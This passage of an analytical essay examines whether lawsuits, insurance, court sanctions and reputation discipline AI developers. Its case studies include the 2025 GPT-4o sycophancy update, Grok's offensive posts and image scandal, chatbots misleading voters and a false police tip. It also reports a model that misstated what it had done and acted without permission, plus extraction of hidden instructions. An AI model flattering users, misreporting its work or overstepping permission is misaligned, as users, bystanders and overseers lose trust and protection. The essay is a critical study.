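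A developer might even argue that a wrong answer is not a defect. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered a newspaper column that mistakenly told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice was hurt, but the court held that under the old directive the bad information didn't make the newspaper a defective product. Under the new directive, information is likewise not a product. It is unsettled whether this protects the developer of a chatbot, which composes its answer for one user.

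American plaintiffs have mostly brought cases about physical harm, which fit product liability better. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a man who says that ChatGPT led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. In Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, parents allege that the chatbot designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that kept their daughter alive. According to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally*, the state's lawsuit also treats ChatGPT as a defective product. If these cases succeed, developers will have a much stronger reason to be careful with medical advice than with payroll advice.

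State legislators have begun to close some of the gaps. A California law in force since January 2026 stops companies that develop or use AI from defending themselves by saying that the AI acted on its own. New York has advanced a bill that, according to Cheong and colleagues, would forbid chatbots to give legal or medical advice and let users sue when they do. The bill would help a misled user more than the drivers, since only the user could sue under it.

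Federal policy may work in the opposite direction. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement aimed chiefly at state liability rules that it believes press developers to distort accurate answers. The Commission reasons that a company may deceive consumers if it secretly steers a model towards aims they didn't ask for. The Stanford commentary notes that this reasoning could also apply to training a model to keep people talking, though the Commission doesn't say so.

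Liability insurers can give clients a constant reason to be careful by charging careless ones more, as law firms' insurers do, but many seem to want less exposure to AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policies for much of the American insurance industry, issued optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general business liability cover.

Insurers that exclude AI from their policies probably do so partly because copies of a model make the same mistakes. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of a claim this year. If their mistakes are independent, the insurer should expect about 10 claims and has less than a one in 500 chance of more than 20. If they all rely on one model and the same fault would affect them all, it has a 1% chance of 1,000 claims at once. An exclusion leaves that risk with the companies that use or sell the model, which may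 make them more careful, but then no insurer with money at stake is checking the model.

### Penalties for the people who file the errors

Courts already punish some AI mistakes by penalizing the people who relied on the model. In *Mata v. Avianca*, which the insurer's complaint cites, a New York judge in 2023 fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for submitting rulings that ChatGPT had invented. In *Park v. Kim*, an appeals court referred a lawyer to its disciplinary panel for a similar filing, and OpenAI paid nothing in either case.

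Lawyers have kept filing fake citations generated by AI. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal judge in Alabama observed that if fines and public embarrassment worked, there wouldn't be so many examples to cite. She therefore chose penalties aimed at the lawyers' careers. She removed three lawyers from the case, reprimanded them publicly, ordered them to show the reprimand to their other clients and to the judges in their other cases, and referred them to the state bar.

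Putting this duty on lawyers is sensible because they can look up a ruling in a minute. The other side's lawyers will also look it up and have every reason to tell the judge what they find. A manager who asks about contractor status has no opponent checking the answer. His company will owe the wages and taxes if someone catches the misclassification, but it starts saving money with the next payroll.

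## What publicised failures have cost AI developers

Judges named the lawyers who cited invented rulings in court filings, and reporters repeated the names. AI developers have had much worse publicity, so what happened to them afterwards is a rough test of whether reputation disciplines them. A developer may fix a fault within days without losing any customers, so the test has to cover both the repair and the effect on the business.

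### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and finished the next day. Users were soon posting conversations in which it praised almost anything. One wrote on Reddit that ChatGPT had called his plan to sell excrement on a stick genius and had encouraged him to put $30,000 into it. Other answers were more worrying. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a user who pretended to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, and ChatGPT supplied them.

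On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's hidden instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. The rollback took about a day and was complete five days after the update's release began.

OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It gave a fuller account three days later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). In the last stage of training, a model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The GPT‑4o update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

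OpenAI's tests before release had generally looked good. It had also run an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's, and those users seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could have confirmed it. The company released the update because of the favourable user data, and later called this "the wrong call".

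This may be the clearest public example of a developer weighing the gain from leniency against the loss. OpenAI had some idea of the gain from its A/B test, but no measure of how much embarrassment would hurt it. Once embarrassed, it reversed itself within days, although its data had shown that users liked the product. People who trust reputation to discipline developers can fairly count this as a success.

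It isn't clear why a model that did well with test users caused such an outcry. Perhaps people enjoy a single flattering reply and object only when they see that everyone gets one. The people who complained may also have been a small and unrepresentative group. The fault was easy to confirm, because anyone could type in a terrible idea and see how the model replied. The programmer Simon Willison wrote on 30 April that several journalists had already contacted him about it, and he called it "a big story" (Willison, 2025).

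Outsiders could also compare the model's behaviour with OpenAI's published standard. Fortune (2025) quoted Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who pointed out that the Model Spec has a section against sycophancy. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator said he had extracted the model's hidden instructions before and after the repair, and published the differences.

### What users did next

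OpenAI put ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million when it withdrew the update, 700 million in August 2025 and more than 800 million that October. The scandal didn't stop ChatGPT from growing, but a smaller loss of users might not show up in these totals. If 1% of users had left over the scandal, ChatGPT would have lost 5 million people and, at that summer's rate of growth, replaced them in about three days.

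In August 2025, users pushed OpenAI in the opposite direction. When it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, many complained that the new model was cold and asked for the old one back, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days. They wanted the ordinary GPT-4o rather than the April update. But a developer that watched both protests could reasonably conclude that customers will punish it for absurd flattery and also for removing too much flattery.

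Users have continued to complain about changes of model. *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) describes users mourning that model and calling its replacement, GPT-6.2, inferior. Some users also say that ChatGPT flatters them as much as ever, but TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* reports five tests by its reviewer, who disagreed.

OpenAI also promised in May 2025 to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality as possible reasons to block a release, even when user tests looked good. In September 2026 it cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It ‘Regressed’ on Safety*, relays the Wall Street Journal's report that the model wasn't always honest about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet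 the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

The cancellation fulfilled the promise, and no public scandal about GPT-6.1 forced it. This suggests that the 2025 episode, or a general fear of another, had a lasting effect on OpenAI's decisions. OpenAI probably gave up little by cancelling, since GPT-6.2 was already reaching users in November. The faults would also have hurt OpenAI's customers, who tend to find out when an agent has lied about finishing their work. They would have had less to complain about if a model had been too generous about employment law.

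### Grok and people who weren't customers

xAI's chatbot Grok answers many questions in public, on the social network X, so its failures have had an audience from the first minute. In May 2025 it began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball and other unrelated subjects. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions and started publishing those instructions. In July, after xAI had told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, Grok praised Hitler and produced the "MechaHitler" posts. xAI deleted posts and suspended Grok's written replies within a day, and apologised four days later.

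Six days after the posts, the American defence department announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million, on the same scale as those it gave Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. But Wired reported that the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for federal agencies, had been about to offer them Grok and dropped the plan because of the posts. The GSA made a deal with xAI in September 2025, at 42 cents per agency. If Wired was right, xAI lost a contract over the scandal, but for less than three months, and the contract was worth very little money.

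The scandal that began in late December 2025 has more in common with a lenient vetting judgment. Users asked Grok to edit photographs of real women, and in some cases children, so that they appeared undressed, and it did. The users got what they asked for and strangers suffered, much as the parcel company gets the answer it wants and the drivers lose their sick pay. One difference is that users posted these images on X, where the victims and everyone else could see them.

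On 9 January 2026 xAI limited image requests on X to paying subscribers. Indonesia and Malaysia then blocked Grok, British and Californian authorities opened investigations, and on 14 January X said it would stop Grok from editing images to show real people in revealing clothes. The two countries later lifted their blocks. During the controversy, xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion from investors, and in February SpaceX bought the company.

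OpenAI took five days to act when the complaints came mainly from its own users, while xAI took more than two weeks to act over the images, and did so only after governments threatened it. This fits Armour and colleagues' finding that firms lose much less when they wrong people who don't trade with them. But this is only one comparison, and xAI differs from OpenAI in other ways, most obviously in marketing itself as less restrained.

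Grok's audience grew through all of these scandals. Its share rose from under 2% to roughly 15% during 2025, in the same app data that showed ChatGPT losing share. X promotes Grok to a very large audience, so Grok's share might have grown faster without the scandals. Some people may also have tried Grok because of them.

### Bad advice before an election

In autumn 2026, several groups tested what chatbots told people about the American midterm elections. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) reports that 29% of answers to general questions in English were incomplete, inaccurate or outdated, and that 12% could have seriously misled a voter. Meta's Muse Spark twice gave the wrong date for Election Day. The Washington Post had chatbots write 3,000 voter guides. Wilkins (2026), in *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit*,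 reports that the chatbots failed to find the congressional district for an exact address 48% of the time, and that 22% of the districts they did name were wrong.

The day before the vote, NPR published its own investigation, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026). Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises its main figures, which come from a study for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In the study, 13.9% of seven chatbots' answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% could have led someone to miss a deadline or turn up on the wrong day. Claude's answers were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten.

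Most of these mistakes, such as false registration deadlines, didn't give users anything they wanted. NPR's own test found something closer to leniency. Its reporters asked five chatbots whom to vote for, and all five declined at first. After the reporters said they were in a hurry, four supplied lists of candidates within two or three prompts. A manager who keeps pressing a model for a yes might get one in the same way.

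Anthropic objected that the researchers had done some of their testing through its API, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The researchers replied that they had compared the API with the public chatbot and found similar answers. Anthropic also said it had recently updated its instructions to Claude on handling requests for voting advice. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers. OpenAI said the candidate experiment was designed to provoke a particular response. SpaceX didn't reply to NPR.

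This episode had much of what earlier sections described as missing. Testers asked many questions, the answers were plainly right or wrong, and the resulting table showed which rival did better. But there is no sign yet that the worst-scoring chatbots lost customers. Pew found that only 8% of American voters had used a chatbot for election information. Anthropic counted requests for advice on whom or what to vote for in about 0.01% of American conversations with Claude during one week of September. Someone who pays for Claude to write code would be unlikely to cancel over poor election answers.

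Anthropic itself revealed another incident. On 18 July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The model was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). CBS News reported that Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days later. Anthropic then disclosed a series of similar incidents, several of them on government websites, according to Law360's *Anthropic Says Claude Gave False Murder Tip To Philly Cops*.

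A company that wants to seem careful has some reason to report its own failures, and Anthropic did so shortly before it filed to sell shares. But the failure was still getting coverage more than two weeks later, when ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) led with a video about the false tip. When a developer doesn't report a failure, the public can take longer to learn of it. The epilepsy death behind one of the lawsuits mentioned earlier happened in February but became public only in October, when the parents sued, according to Cara's *A Woman Asked ChatGPT How to Get Off Her Seizure Meds* (2026).

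### Anthropic's slower third quarter

Customers seem to react when a model becomes less useful to them, and people cite Anthropic's third quarter of 2026 as the example. *Anthropic’s growth just flattened (really)* (Blodget, 2026) reports revenue of $4.8 billion in the first quarter, $11.6 billion in the second and $16.8 billion in the third. Quarterly growth slowed from 141% to a still rapid 45%. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) adds that the company returned to an operating loss.

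Mowshowitz lists several causes, including three unpopular Opus models and customers' concerns about how Anthropic's Fable model retains their data. The concern about data is arguably a matter of trust. He doesn't estimate how much each cause contributed.

Other evidence points to causes unrelated to whether people liked Opus. SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026) reports data from the payments company Ramp on more than 85,000 American businesses, which show that the heaviest spenders' total spending on AI of all kinds peaked in July. Zhao, in a Chinese article whose title calls Anthropic's results "good but not good enough", points to competition from cheaper open models and to record low prices for Anthropic's tokens (the units of text that developers charge for), which can let customers use a model more and still pay less.

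Lü (2026), in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of September, when the market had expected nearly $70 billion. OpenAI should have benefited if Anthropic's customers were leaving because they disliked its models. Weaker spending across the industry would explain both companies' disappointing results, though OpenAI may still have won some of Anthropic's customers.

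Even the claim that Anthropic barely grew during the summer depends on an uncertain figure. Zhao cites an estimate of 3.4% to 6.6% growth a month, with August and September revenue inferred from July's. Growth was just under 4% a month if July's revenue was $5.4 billion, but nearly 12% if it was $5.0 billion. Disliked models may therefore have cost Anthropic something, but nobody has shown how much, and the dislike was about how well the models worked, not whether their advice was too lenient.

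### Share prices

Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent, have twice fallen sharply after AI mistakes. In February 2023 an advertisement for its chatbot Bard contained a false claim about the James Webb Space Telescope, and the shares fell by nearly 8% in a day, cutting the company's market value by about $100 billion. A year later Google's Gemini produced racially diverse pictures of Nazi-era German soldiers. Google stopped it from generating images of people, and the shares fell by more than 4% the next Monday. The shares recovered within about three months the first time and within a month the second.

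Lost trust is only one possible reason for these falls. Microsoft had presented its AI search engine the day before the Bard fall, and investors may have decided that Google was behind. In both cases, investors were probably judging Google's ability to compete more than its honesty.

None of these figures isolates the effect of lost trust, which Armour and colleagues were able to isolate for British financial firms. AI scandals are harder to study this way because they unfold over days, among product launches and other news. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI also had no publicly traded shares at the time of their incidents.

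A good study would need many incidents as well. If a company's shares typically move by 2% a day for company-specific reasons, they move by about 3.5% over three days, which would easily hide a 1% loss from damaged trust. To have an 80% chance of detecting an average loss of that size, a researcher would need about 94 incidents, none of which coincided with other major news.

### What a quick repair shows

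A developer that repairs a fault within days evidently expected to lose something by waiting. If customers then stay, they may have stayed because of the repair, or they may never have cared. The lack of a lasting loss is therefore weaker evidence against reputation's influence than it appears, because the fear of losing customers may have prompted the repair. A developer that ignored a scandal would be a better test. xAI came closest to doing this with the images, and Grok kept its users, but governments stepped in before anyone could see what customers alone would have done.

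The GPT-4o fault was also unusually easy to see. If one user in a million posts an absurd reply each week, 500 million weekly users produce 500 posts a week. Now suppose 50,000 of those users ask each week whether a business plan is lawful, 3% get a lenient answer, and one lenient answer in 10,000 becomes public, as in the earlier example. About one case would become public every seven weeks, and each would look like an isolated mistake.

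OpenAI's fix also only restored the previous version of GPT-4o. The company said it had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in that model for some time. Every model that Conlon and Schwardmann later tested still tended to side with the user.
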